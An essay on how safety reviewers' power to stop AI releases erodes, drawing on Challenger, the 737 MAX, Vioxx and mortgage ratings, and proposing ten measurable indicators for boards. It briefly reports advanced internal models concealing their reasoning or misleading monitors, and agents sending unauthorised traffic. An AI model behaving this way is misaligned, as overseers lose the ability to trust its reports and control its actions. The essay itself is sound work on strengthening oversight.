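Anthropic's share-offering documents, filed in October 2026, show who could overrule the chief executive. According to Fortune, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. That control ends if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, though the terms allow amendments.

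This structure protects Anthropic's reviewers from one source of pressure, because public shareholders who want a faster release cannot vote out directors who support a delay. Boeing's and Moody's directors had no such protection. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises the company, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it has a "unique governance structure" and a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture.

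Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives reviewers less protection from the founders. Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive, decides on releases with the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the two approve a dangerous model, the Trust can replace directors, and a new board majority could replace the chief executive. That threat may influence decisions over months or years, but electing new directors would take too long to stop a release that is days away. To do that, the Trust would need to hear about the dispute beforehand and have the right to suspend the release while it investigated. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Trust briefings and a right to request outside review, but no right to suspend a release.

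### Google DeepMind and the rest of the industry

Google DeepMind has written down less about who decides. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google could make a model that had reached a capability threshold generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance function" had found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The framework mentioned several bodies that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

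Google's 2025 framework required a council's approval, which is a stronger check on paper than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only give advice. But the framework did not state which council had the final word, how its members voted or whether an executive could overrule them. Google could therefore have moved a decision from an independent-minded council to a more compliant one without changing the framework. Critics would have had no earlier promise to compare with the new practice, unlike Anthropic's critics, who could quote the promise that the company had dropped.

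*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process, including whether they have a risk officer and internal auditors. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

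The low scores cannot be evidence of erosion, because the study scored each framework at one point in time. They mostly reflect practices that companies had never put in writing. They also do not show how anyone behaved. A company gets no credit for an internal audit team that its framework omits, but it can get full marks for describing a veto that nobody dares to use. The study came out before Anthropic's version 3.0, so it does not reflect the loss of the pause commitment.

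The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers more than the companies' frameworks. Independent experts grade each company on public information and its answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta and xAI were in the D range. The grades combine six areas, from current harms to information sharing, so a company can improve its grade without giving any reviewer more power. Disclosing more can also raise a company's grade. A low grade for Meta or xAI could therefore mean that nobody there can stop a release, or that somebody can but the company has not said so.

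## What the cases share and where AI differs

A safety framework is a poor guide to how reviewers will fare once a delay costs a great deal of money. Older industries have faced this pressure, and their failures are useful evidence of how stop authority erodes. The sample is biased, though, because people mostly study cases that went wrong.

### Four failures side by side

| | Challenger | Mortgage ratings | 737 MAX | Vioxx |
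|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the reviewer? | Thiokol, whose customer was NASA | The agency, out of the banks' fees | Boeing | The FDA, which could not spend company fees on monitoring until 2002 |
| Who could overrule? | Thiokol's managers | Nobody in the agency, but the bank could go to a rival | Boeing's managers in practice; FAA managers for the FAA's own specialists | The FDA's new-drugs office |
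| What pressure rose? | The flight schedule | The number of deals and the threat of losing clients | Competition from Airbus | Deadlines for approving new drugs |
| What changed first? | Engineers accepted a damaged O-ring | A manager refused an analyst's request for loan data | The FAA let Boeing appoint the reviewers | Nothing obvious, since the safety office could only advise |
| Who knew? | Engineers and middle managers, but not the launch director | Analysts and their managers | Boeing engineers and some unit members, but few people at the FAA | Merck and the FDA, then doctors who read the label |
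| How long from first warning to public harm? | About four years (1981 to 1986) | About six years (2001 to 2007) | About six years (2012 to 2018) | Nearly five years (1999 to 2004) |

The intervals depend on what counts as the first warning. For the 737 MAX, the interval falls to less than three years if it is measured from the unit member's question about the single sensor in December 2015 rather than from the simulator test of 2012.

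In all of the cases, reviewers had too little time or information, and people who knew about the danger failed to get the work stopped. But the problems did not develop in the same order. At NASA the standard weakened first, while at Boeing the reporting line did. The FDA's safety office had little authority from the start.

Open overrides came late or not at all, and this pattern in the timing does hold up fairly well. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers the night before the launch, after years in which everyone had grown used to damaged O-rings. Rating committees kept approving deals by majority vote. Nobody at the FAA overruled the unit members who had doubts about MCAS, because the FAA never heard from them. FAA managers did overrule specialists about the rudder cable before the crashes, but the cable played no part in the crashes. A board that relied on overrides to alert it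 would have had a few hours' warning at Thiokol and probably none at Moody's.

### What failures alone cannot show

Suppose that 100 products go through safety review, that 5 of them later cause serious harm, and that overworked reviewers handled all 5. If overworked reviewers also handled 60 of the 95 harmless products, then 5 of their 65 products caused harm, or about 8 per cent, which is not much above the overall rate of 5 per cent. If they handled only 10 of the harmless ones, the rate is 5 in 15, or 33 per cent, and overwork is a serious warning sign. An investigator who reads only the files on the 5 harmful products can't tell which is the case, because those files don't show how many harmless products had overworked reviewers.

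Political scientists have argued for decades about how to select cases. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies that had selected their cases by outcome. When she used cases selected without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed every time. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used simulations to compare rules for selecting cases and found that some were far more reliable than others for inferring causes.

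Collier and Mahoney warn in *Insights and Pitfalls* of "complexification based on extreme cases". A disaster may need an unusual combination of causes, and someone who studies only disasters may mistake the unusual causes for the important ones. They also think that critics of case studies often get stuck because they haven't agreed on what the outcome is or what to compare it with. The same problem arises here, because the outcome could be that reviewers lost their power or that people were harmed, and one can happen without the other. The FDA's leaders overruled their reviewers on eteplirsen, for example, but no disaster like Vioxx followed.

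Some of the signs are clearly common even where no disaster follows. Many respondents to Boeing's 2016 survey, across a range of airliners, had perceived pressure, but most of those airliners had no such crashes. Nearly a fifth of the FDA reviewers who answered a 2002 survey had felt pressure to approve a drug, yet few drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons. The surveys asked different questions, but they suggest that an auditor who treated every report of pressure as a sign of coming disaster would nearly always be wrong.

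Griffin and Tang's work on CDO ratings and Carpenter and colleagues' work on FDA deadlines avoid the problem because the researchers did not select cases based on failure. These studies support two of the warning signs, unexplained departures from a method and decisions bunched just before a deadline, though the FDA evidence is contested. Support for the other signs, such as a change in reporting lines, comes mostly from the disasters.

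Hindsight makes matters worse, because people who know how a story ends tend to believe they would have seen it coming. *Improving learning through interactive case studies* recalls that the official inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash warned of "the misleading light of hindsight". The table's row on who knew is the most vulnerable to this bias. The question about the single sensor stands out today, but Boeing's engineers presumably asked thousands of questions about the MAX, most of which turned out not to matter. One remedy would be to give auditors the files of several aircraft programmes, with the names removed, and see whether they could pick out the one that failed.

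The cases in which authority held offer a partial check. Pfizer stopped its trial even though the monitoring committee could only advise, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though the safety staff worked for the company. So a reviewer does not necessarily fail because it can only advise, is paid by the company or faces heavy commercial pressure, even when all three are true.

The most useful comparison is between Pfizer's committee, which had a limit for excess deaths and recommended stopping, and the Vioxx committee, which had no such limit for heart attacks and let the trial continue. The trials also differed in other ways, including how strong the evidence was. Still, a limit set in advance seems to be one of the more likely protections for a reviewer, and GPT-6.1 Astra had also failed tests. The successes are a selected sample too, because the public hears about a refusal when a company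 wants to announce it or cannot hide it.

### Where AI differs

AI developers face the same kind of commercial pressure as the companies in the older cases, but on a larger scale. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Other features of the AI industry have no close parallel in the older cases.

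American AI developers mostly don't need outside approval to sell their models, whereas Merck needed the FDA's to sell Vioxx and Boeing needed the FAA's to sell the MAX. The government can step in afterwards, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. But Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything. The lack of required outside approval makes erosion more likely, because an executive who overrules a reviewer doesn't have to persuade anyone else. It also makes erosion harder to see, since no regulator has a record of the decision.

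A regulator does not always prevent a failure, as the 737 MAX showed. Rosenbacke and colleagues give another example. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA had been worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but not the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

AI developers also have weaker tests. Pfizer's committee could count deaths, but by early 2026 Anthropic's models had outgrown most of the tests for whether they might dangerously speed up research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Tests may also be getting less informative. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports researchers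 saying that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for monitors.

Weak tests make erosion more likely because a reviewer without a clear result has little evidence to justify delaying a launch. They also hide erosion, because if 16 colleagues give mixed answers and the company goes ahead, an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewers gave in to pressure or made a reasonable call.

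The scarcity of people who can judge a frontier model has mixed effects. Each reviewer has more to review, so their real authority falls, as it did at Moody's. But reviewers can also find other work easily, which should make threats less effective. An AI safety researcher who upsets a manager can often join a rival, whereas a member of Boeing's certification unit who did so risked their career. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", had worked at OpenAI before. Resignations like that make trouble easier to see, but the people most willing to object may leave first, and those who stay may find it easier to agree. A company could then go from many objections to none in a year without threatening anyone.

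In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their products were advancing too fast, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis broadly agreed. Chief executives in the older industries did not say this about their products. Such statements could help a reviewer, who can quote them back to the chief executive, but they mostly make erosion harder to see, because a company's announcements are the same whether its leader is cautious or its reviewer is powerful. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what their companies did. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. The calls for a pause that it examined would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China,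 stopped at the same time.

### Models at work before release

AI developers usually put their newest model to work inside the company well before the public can use it, including on building the models that will replace it, whereas Boeing did not fly paying passengers on the MAX until the FAA had certified it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that only a system's developer can use it. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic staff in August 2026 were already heavily using an unreleased model, known as Model 2, to write software and automate engineering, and it was more capable than the company's Mythos 5.

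An internal model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's systems. Stix and colleagues reviewed rules for other hazardous products, such as pesticides, new chemicals and dangerous biological agents, and found that oversight often begins before a product reaches the market, with risk assessments and limits on who may handle the material. By contrast, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the AI systems that are hardest to control are used where outsiders can see least. Customers and journalists find many of the faults in a public model, and companies often respond by fixing them, but nobody outside the company is in a position to find the faults in an internal one.

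Review has also tended to come late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of its latest model had finished only after broad internal deployment. A year earlier, Future of Life Institute (2025) had put similar questions to three companies, one of which had no formal risk management requirements for internal use. After broad internal deployment, the release decision concerns a model that hundreds of employees already rely on, and a reviewer who objects is asking them to give it up.

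A veto over releases also has no effect if the company never plans a release. Mills reports that people at both Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. A safety committee could get a release cancelled and still have no say over what the model does inside the company. The models behind the Hugging Face breach had not been released either. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

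Internal use mainly makes erosion harder to see, but it also means a release veto covers fewer decisions. Even a technical lapse can last a long time. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for eleven months of work by contractors, covering 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). That may have been an oversight in which no one overruled a reviewer, but a missing approval could go uncorrected for just as long.

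Companies have started to close the gap. OpenAI now has an alignment test that can block internal use, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. Anthropic also delayed full staff use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). New laws in California, New York and the European Union require some private reports to regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these reports should cover how the company governs internal use as well as what the models can do. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* would go further, allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own research.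 A single decision would then cover both internal use and release, though a company might respond by releasing models too soon.

### Does the analogy mislead?

The best argument against the comparison is that weak reviewers are a smaller problem for AI developers than ignorance of how their models will behave. Boeing's engineers could work out what a faulty sensor would do, and some did, but nobody can reliably predict what a model more capable than its testers will do. A committee with a binding veto might approve a catastrophic model in good faith, while indicators borrowed from aircraft certification reassured the board.

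The people in charge of AI developers may also have different motives. Losses on a bad mortgage bond fell largely on other people, but an AI catastrophe could kill the developers' own leaders. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Leaders who believe anything like that have a strong personal reason to listen to a reviewer. OpenAI and Anthropic held back several times in 2026, though this put them at some disadvantage.

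Stop authority matters more when reviewers don't know how dangerous a system is, because the result then depends on who has to prove their case, as it did at Thiokol. Reviewers in the earlier cases often lacked knowledge too, partly because nobody had given them the time or the data. Good motives don't prevent reviewers from being overruled. Nobody at NASA or Boeing wanted a crash, and an AI chief executive who fears human extinction and thinks a rival's model would be more dangerous can overrule a reviewer in the sincere belief that this is the safer choice.

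The objection is right that warnings can develop faster at AI developers. In the older cases, they built up over about four to six years, which left time for surveys, audits and hearings, though few people used them well. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, and an audit in July revealed what it meant. A board that surveyed its reviewers once a year could miss such a sequence entirely.

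## Indicators of erosion and how to measure them

Signs of erosion can build up within months, so they are useful only to a board that checks them every quarter. The ten indicators in the table come from records that a developer already keeps or could easily start keeping, and each has a precedent in the older industries or at an AI developer. A bad figure should prompt an inquiry but does not prove erosion, because each indicator can also change for harmless reasons.

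| Indicator | What to calculate | Records to use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overrides | Share of recorded objections that management overrode, and share of overrides with written reasons | Review minutes and decision memos |
| 2. Unmet conditions | Share of releases with safety conditions unmet, and share of conditions past their deadline | List of conditions, with an owner and a date for each |
| 3. Review time | Working days from complete test results to decision, relative to the size of the change; share of launch dates fixed before review | Review timestamps and release calendar |
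| 4. Late rule changes | Number of approvals that the rules of 90 days earlier would have blocked | Old versions of the safety framework and test pass marks |
| 5. Reclassified work | Share of releases and internal deployments that skipped review | Deployment logs, compared with the list of reviews |
| 6. Control over reviewers | Share of reviewers whose appointment, pay or removal depends on someone responsible for a product | Personnel records |
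| 7. Resources | Reviewer hours and computing power per review | Timesheets, budgets and computing logs |
| 8. Burden of proof | Share of inconclusive reviews that ended in approval | Decision memos |
| 9. Pressure | Share of reviewers who report pressure to change a finding | Anonymous survey |
| 10. Treatment of objectors | Share of objectors who left, moved or lost duties within a year, compared with other reviewers | Objection log, matched with personnel records |

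A developer has to choose its own measure of how large a change is, such as the extra computing power used in training or the rise in a model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. It should then use the same measure every quarter.

### What happens to objections

Some overrides are normal. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the files on all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. FDA staff had recorded a disagreement in 42 of the files, and in 12 they had disagreed about whether to approve the drug. A developer with recorded disputes over about 7 per cent of its approvals would therefore not be unusual. The real figure at the FDA may have been higher, because the study could count only disagreements that had been written down.

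Management may also override a reviewer because the evidence has changed. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, tracked votes by the FDA's outside advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. Of 66 new drugs that committees voted against, the FDA had approved 8 a year after the vote. Excluding drugs that a committee voted on again, it had approved 20 of 60 by November 2022. Many of the later approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had new data. An auditor should therefore separate overrides based on new evidence from those based on evidence the reviewer had already seen.

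An auditor cannot judge a decision to delay a shutdown without written reasons. In late 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered ordering the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection. It initially decided that the plant did not meet several safety factors, but then let it run until mid-February 2002. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC gave no rationale for more than a year, and its own risk estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. After the shutdown, the plant's owner found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin lining, not designed to hold the pressure, still kept the water in. The NRC may have had good reasons for waiting, but GAO could not judge them because staff had written so little down.

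Unmet conditions are closely related to overrides. Of the 12 drugs whose approval FDA staff had disputed, the agency approved 11 with a follow-up requirement or a plan for managing the risk. Conditions seem to be a common way to settle such disputes, and they can work well if somebody enforces them, but the FDA often struggled to enforce its requirements for follow-up studies. Some conditions are harmless to leave unmet at release because they can only be met afterward, such as monitoring how customers use a model. An unmet condition is more worrying if the product team could have met it by delaying the release, for example to repair a filter. An auditor can ask how long each condition would have taken to meet and count how many are overdue.

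The tenth indicator is how often people who object leave or move. Kolchinsky's departure from his group at Moody's is one precedent. AI researchers change jobs often, so the developer needs to compare objectors with colleagues who did similar work and did not object. If 3 of 10 objectors (30 per cent) leave or move within a year, compared with 4 of 40 other reviewers (10 per cent), the gap deserves a closer look, although chance alone would produce one at least this large about 13 per cent of the time. Interviews with the three objectors by someone outside their reporting line would probably reveal more than the percentages.

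### Timetables, rules and scope

Carpenter and colleagues' contested work on FDA deadlines gives some statistical support for treating short reviews and fixed launch dates as warning signs. Reviews can also get shorter because reviewers have better tools or joined the project earlier. To tell the difference, an outside team could repeat a few of the short reviews at the old length and see whether it finds anything the short reviews missed.

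Companies need launch dates for planning, so setting one before review is not in itself a bad sign. Whether the dates ever change is a more useful indicator. A developer that sets ten dates before review and postpones three of the launches after reviewers find problems is treating its dates as provisional. If it never postpones a launch, reviewers will probably come to treat the dates as deadlines.

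Changes to the rules are harder to judge because people often discover a rule is bad only when they try to apply it. The FDA's new standard for aducanumab and Anthropic's removal of a research threshold both came at a suspicious moment, but both organisations could defend the change on its merits. A developer can test its own changes by applying the previous rules to its recent decisions and counting how many would have been different. It should also record who proposed each change and whether it made approval easier. If changes were equally likely to tighten or loosen the rules, the chance of eight in a row loosening them would be 1 in 256. A simple safeguard is to apply a new rule only to models submitted after its adoption.

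The fifth indicator covers work that never reaches the reviewers, sometimes because of a label like the one Boeing staff planned for MCAS. An override rate cannot detect this. Daval and colleagues found that FDA decisions agreed with 88 per cent of advisory committee votes, and that this share stayed fairly consistent over time. But the number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021.

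Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have become more selective because meetings take a lot of time and effort. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a later review of the research, takes their results as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. Both explanations are plausible, and counting meetings can't show which is right. An AI developer could investigate by mixing 30 updates that skipped review with 30 that did not, then asking reviewers which ones they would have wanted to see, without telling them which had skipped review. If the reviewers choose half of those that skipped review, the developer is excluding too much.

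### The reviewers' position

Reporting lines change rarely, so the sixth indicator will stay the same for many quarters and then jump. Boeing started appointing the members of its certification unit years before anyone saw the effects on the 737 MAX. Moving reviewers under a product or research executive may also be a sensible way to involve them earlier. The developer should note the date of the move and compare the other nine indicators before and after it, especially the number of objections and the stage at which reviewers raise them.

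Resources per review can fall because automated tests have replaced manual ones, or because the company has launched more products without hiring more reviewers, as Moody's did with CDOs. Repeating a sample of the automated reviews by hand would help to distinguish the two. The computing power that managers promised is also worth comparing with what the safety team received, because OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had trouble getting its share. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to provide adequate resources for managing risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company could use hours and computing power per review to help show that it does.

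An auditor can check who bears the burden of proof by collecting the memos in which reviewers called the evidence inconclusive and counting how many of those products the developer approved. At Thiokol the burden fell on the engineers who objected, whereas OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts it on those who want to keep training. Approving an inconclusive case can be reasonable if the worst outcome is minor, such as a clumsy translation, so the developer should sort products by potential harm before testing. If it approves most of the inconclusive cases in the most dangerous group, the burden of proof has moved to the reviewers.

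Surveys at Boeing and the FDA are precedents for measuring pressure, but the pressure reported in both could have been innocent, such as a scientific argument or an ordinary deadline. In a better survey, reviewers would report who pressured them, what that person wanted changed, and whether they changed it. The questions would cover the past three months, keep the same wording each time the survey is run, and include Boeing's question about fear of reporting.

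A yearly survey is probably too infrequent. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) matched 7,467 survey responses from 42 sites of a chemical manufacturer with more than 14,000 incident records. Sites where employees thought the company gave safety a low priority had more incidents afterwards, but the survey stopped being a useful predictor of the more severe incidents after three months.

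Frequent surveys can also make people answer carelessly. The US Navy collected 110,014 responses to a 61-question safety survey of its aircrews over eight years, and researchers could not find a consistent pattern in the answers. Respondents who finished faster were more likely to keep choosing the most common answer. *An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) narrowed the usable data to 12 questions and 23,442 responses from people who had spent long enough answering. A developer would do better to ask five or six questions each quarter and tell staff what it did about the answers.

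AI developers have said little about such surveys in public. Of the safety frameworks scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), only xAI's mentioned surveying employees, and xAI proposed to ask them about future developments in AI, not about pressure. xAI did promise to let staff report concerns anonymously. Anonymous reporting is useful, but a survey can also reach people who would never file a report.

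### A developer over four quarters

Suppose the imagined developer's safety committee reviews 12 models or major updates each quarter, and the size of the changes stays about the same. The last column shows an alternative fourth quarter in which the developer's models have become safer.

| Measure | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q4 if models are safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, out of 12 reviews | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
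| Objections during development | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Objections at final review | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Overrides of final objections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overrides with written reasons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Releases with conditions unmet | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Median review time, working days | 15 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Launch dates fixed before review | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Updates that skipped review | 5 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 6 |
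| Reviewers reporting pressure | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 6 of 16 | 2 of 20 |
| Serious faults found by retesting five approved models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The board might see only the first row, which shows refusals falling from three to none. The head of product could truthfully report this as a sign that teams were submitting better models, but overwork, fear or skipped reviews would produce the same figures. Because the first row is identical in both versions of the fourth quarter, the board cannot use it to tell these explanations apart.

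The number of overrides is no more helpful, since it stays at one per quarter. As a share of objections at final review, overrides rise from 14 per cent to 100 per cent because reviewers have almost stopped objecting. The only change in management's behaviour was that it stopped writing down its reasons, but a director who looked at just the percentage might think management had become far more aggressive.

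The other rows make safer models an unlikely explanation. Objections fell both during development and at the end, and the retests found two serious faults. If the models had become safer, the retests would have found little, and reviewers could have raised more problems during development and fewer at the end, as in the last column. The growing number of updates that skipped review may be part of the problem, but it cannot account for faults in models that the committee approved.

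To tell whether the cause is overwork or fear, the board could ask for the reviewers' notes on the two faulty models. If the notes do not mention the faults, five days was probably too short to find them, and the company needs more reviewers or later launch dates. If a reviewer noted a fault in a draft but left it out of the final report, the cause is probably fear, which hiring will not solve. Both causes could be present in this example, since review time has fallen by two-thirds and more than a third of reviewers report pressure.

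A director can combine this evidence in a rough calculation. Suppose the director initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that stop authority has eroded, or odds of 1 to 4. The fall in refusals is about equally likely whether or not authority has eroded, so the odds stay the same. If such short reviews are three times as likely when authority has eroded, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. If the rise in reported pressure is two and a half times as likely, the probability rises to 65 per cent, and if the retest results are four times as likely, it rises to 88 per cent.

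These multipliers are guesses, and the calculation treats each sign as independent evidence. But one rushed launch could cause both short reviews and complaints about pressure, in which case the complaints add less. If the complaints multiplied the odds by only 1.25, the probability before the retests would be 48 per cent, not 65. Ten indicators that all respond to the same busy month provide little more evidence than one. This makes the retests especially valuable, since they do not depend on what reviewers or managers say.

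### How little 12 reviews can show

Even a correct count can mislead when there are few reviews. Let $p$ be the true refusal rate, meaning the chance that the committee would refuse a typical submission. If the reviews are independent, the chance of 12 approvals in a row is $(1-p)^{12}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

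$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

A committee that refuses about one submission in five could therefore easily refuse none in the fourth quarter. The upper limit on the refusal rate falls to about 12 per cent with no refusals in 24 reviews, and to 6 per cent with none in 48.

The reviews may not be independent either. If the 12 submissions are three versions each of four models, the committee will tend to make the same decision on every version of a model. In the extreme case, the company has only four independent results, and the upper limit rises to 53 per cent.

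The decline from three refusals to none is also weak evidence of a change. If three refusals were distributed at random among the 24 reviews in the first and fourth quarters, all three would fall in the first quarter about 11 per cent of the time. A board that demanded an explanation for every such decline would often get explanations for declines that happened by chance.

Construction and other industries have had this problem with the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid, adjusted for hours worked. Companies use it to compare projects and contractors. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues analysed 17 years of data in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020) and found that recordable injuries occurred almost entirely at random. They found no discernible association between the rate and deaths at work,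 and concluded that comparing teams or companies by it was nearly always invalid.

A developer can get more information by counting events that happen more often than refusals, such as objections, questions from reviewers and days of delay. It can also pool several quarters, but it will then notice changes later. An auditor could also test the committee by slipping in submissions that each contain a serious fault known only to the auditor, such as a misread test result in a safety report. If the committee catches all 12 faults, the same formula gives a true miss rate for such faults that is probably no higher than 22 per cent. Reviewers would need to know that such tests happen, though not when, and the auditor would have to step in before anyone acted on an approval.

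### Gaming the indicators

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a company that pays a bonus for a month without injuries may get fewer reports and just as many injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) mentions an American government audit that suggested that as many as two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or would lose a reward.

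If a board wants to see refusals, managers can stage them. For example, a product team submits a version it never planned to release, the committee refuses it, and the team submits the real version a week later. The refusal is recorded but doesn't affect the planned release. To guard against this, the board can count only refusals of products that already had a launch date or waiting customers, and record how many days each refusal delayed the launch. Directors should be suspicious if the committee issued eight refusals in a year and none delayed a launch.

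Objections can also disappear before anyone records them. A manager might ask reviewers to telephone before putting a concern in writing, and then settle it on the call. This is often efficient, because many concerns turn out to be misunderstandings, but it keeps the objection out of the first, second and tenth indicators. Reviewers could instead submit short written opinions before they meet, in a system that keeps every version. The quarterly survey could also ask whether they had a serious concern that does not appear in the record. The log is incomplete if, for example, six reviewers say yes and it contains only one objection.

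Merging separate opinions into one report has a similar effect. MacGregor and colleagues could count disagreements at the FDA because each discipline wrote its own review. They warned that the integrated reviews the agency had started publishing instead might hide such disagreements in future. A developer may reasonably want an integrated report because it is easier to read, but the report should also keep the individual opinions. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but this helps only if the records include the disagreements.

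Managers could also split a large update into small ones that each fall below the limit for review, or rename unmet conditions as "follow-up work". An auditor can catch splitting by adding up all the changes to a model since its last full review. To catch renaming, the auditor can read a sample of approvals and list everything that somebody promised to do later, whatever the company calls it.

Good figures create a subtler problem if they lead to less scrutiny. The NRC rated the operator of Davis-Besse a "good performer" during the years when the corrosion was probably spreading, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Its inspectors had seen signs of leaking acid but did not recognise their importance or fully report them. A developer should therefore retest some approved models at random every quarter, however good its indicators look. It should also avoid tying managers'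 bonuses to the indicators, because that would give managers more reason to manufacture good figures.

### How well leading indicators have predicted accidents

Nobody seems to have tested indicators like these ten on AI developers. The closest research is on safety climate (employees' shared view of how much their organisation prioritises safety) in industries such as construction, nuclear power and offshore oil.

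*Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) examined 48 studies of safety climate, audits, new procedures and other leading indicators. It found evidence in 27 of them that better scores went with fewer injuries, accidents or similar events. The effect was unclear in 20, and one found no effect. None of the studies was a controlled experiment, and the review judged more than four-fifths to have a moderate or high risk of bias. It concluded that the studies gave only weak evidence that improving an indicator makes a workplace safer.

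Nuclear power provides one of the more thorough tests of whether safety culture surveys track safety performance. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites in 2010. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in the same year and the next, including unplanned reactor shutdowns and staff errors. Higher scores went with better results on 6 measures in 2010 and 7 in 2011, but on only 3 in both years. The significant correlations were between −0.26 and −0.45, so differences in safety culture accounted for roughly 7 to 21 per cent of the variation between sites. Correlations of this size would help a regulator decide which sites to examine first, but they are far too weak to identify which plant will have an accident.

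Morrow and colleagues found that the NRC received more allegations of safety problems in 2011 about sites where staff had been less willing to raise concerns in 2010 (a correlation of −0.38). The correlation with allegations in 2010 was weaker and could have been due to chance. They suggest that people may turn to the regulator when they lose confidence in their own company's procedures. At an AI developer, a rise in complaints to outsiders while internal objections fall would be a similar warning.

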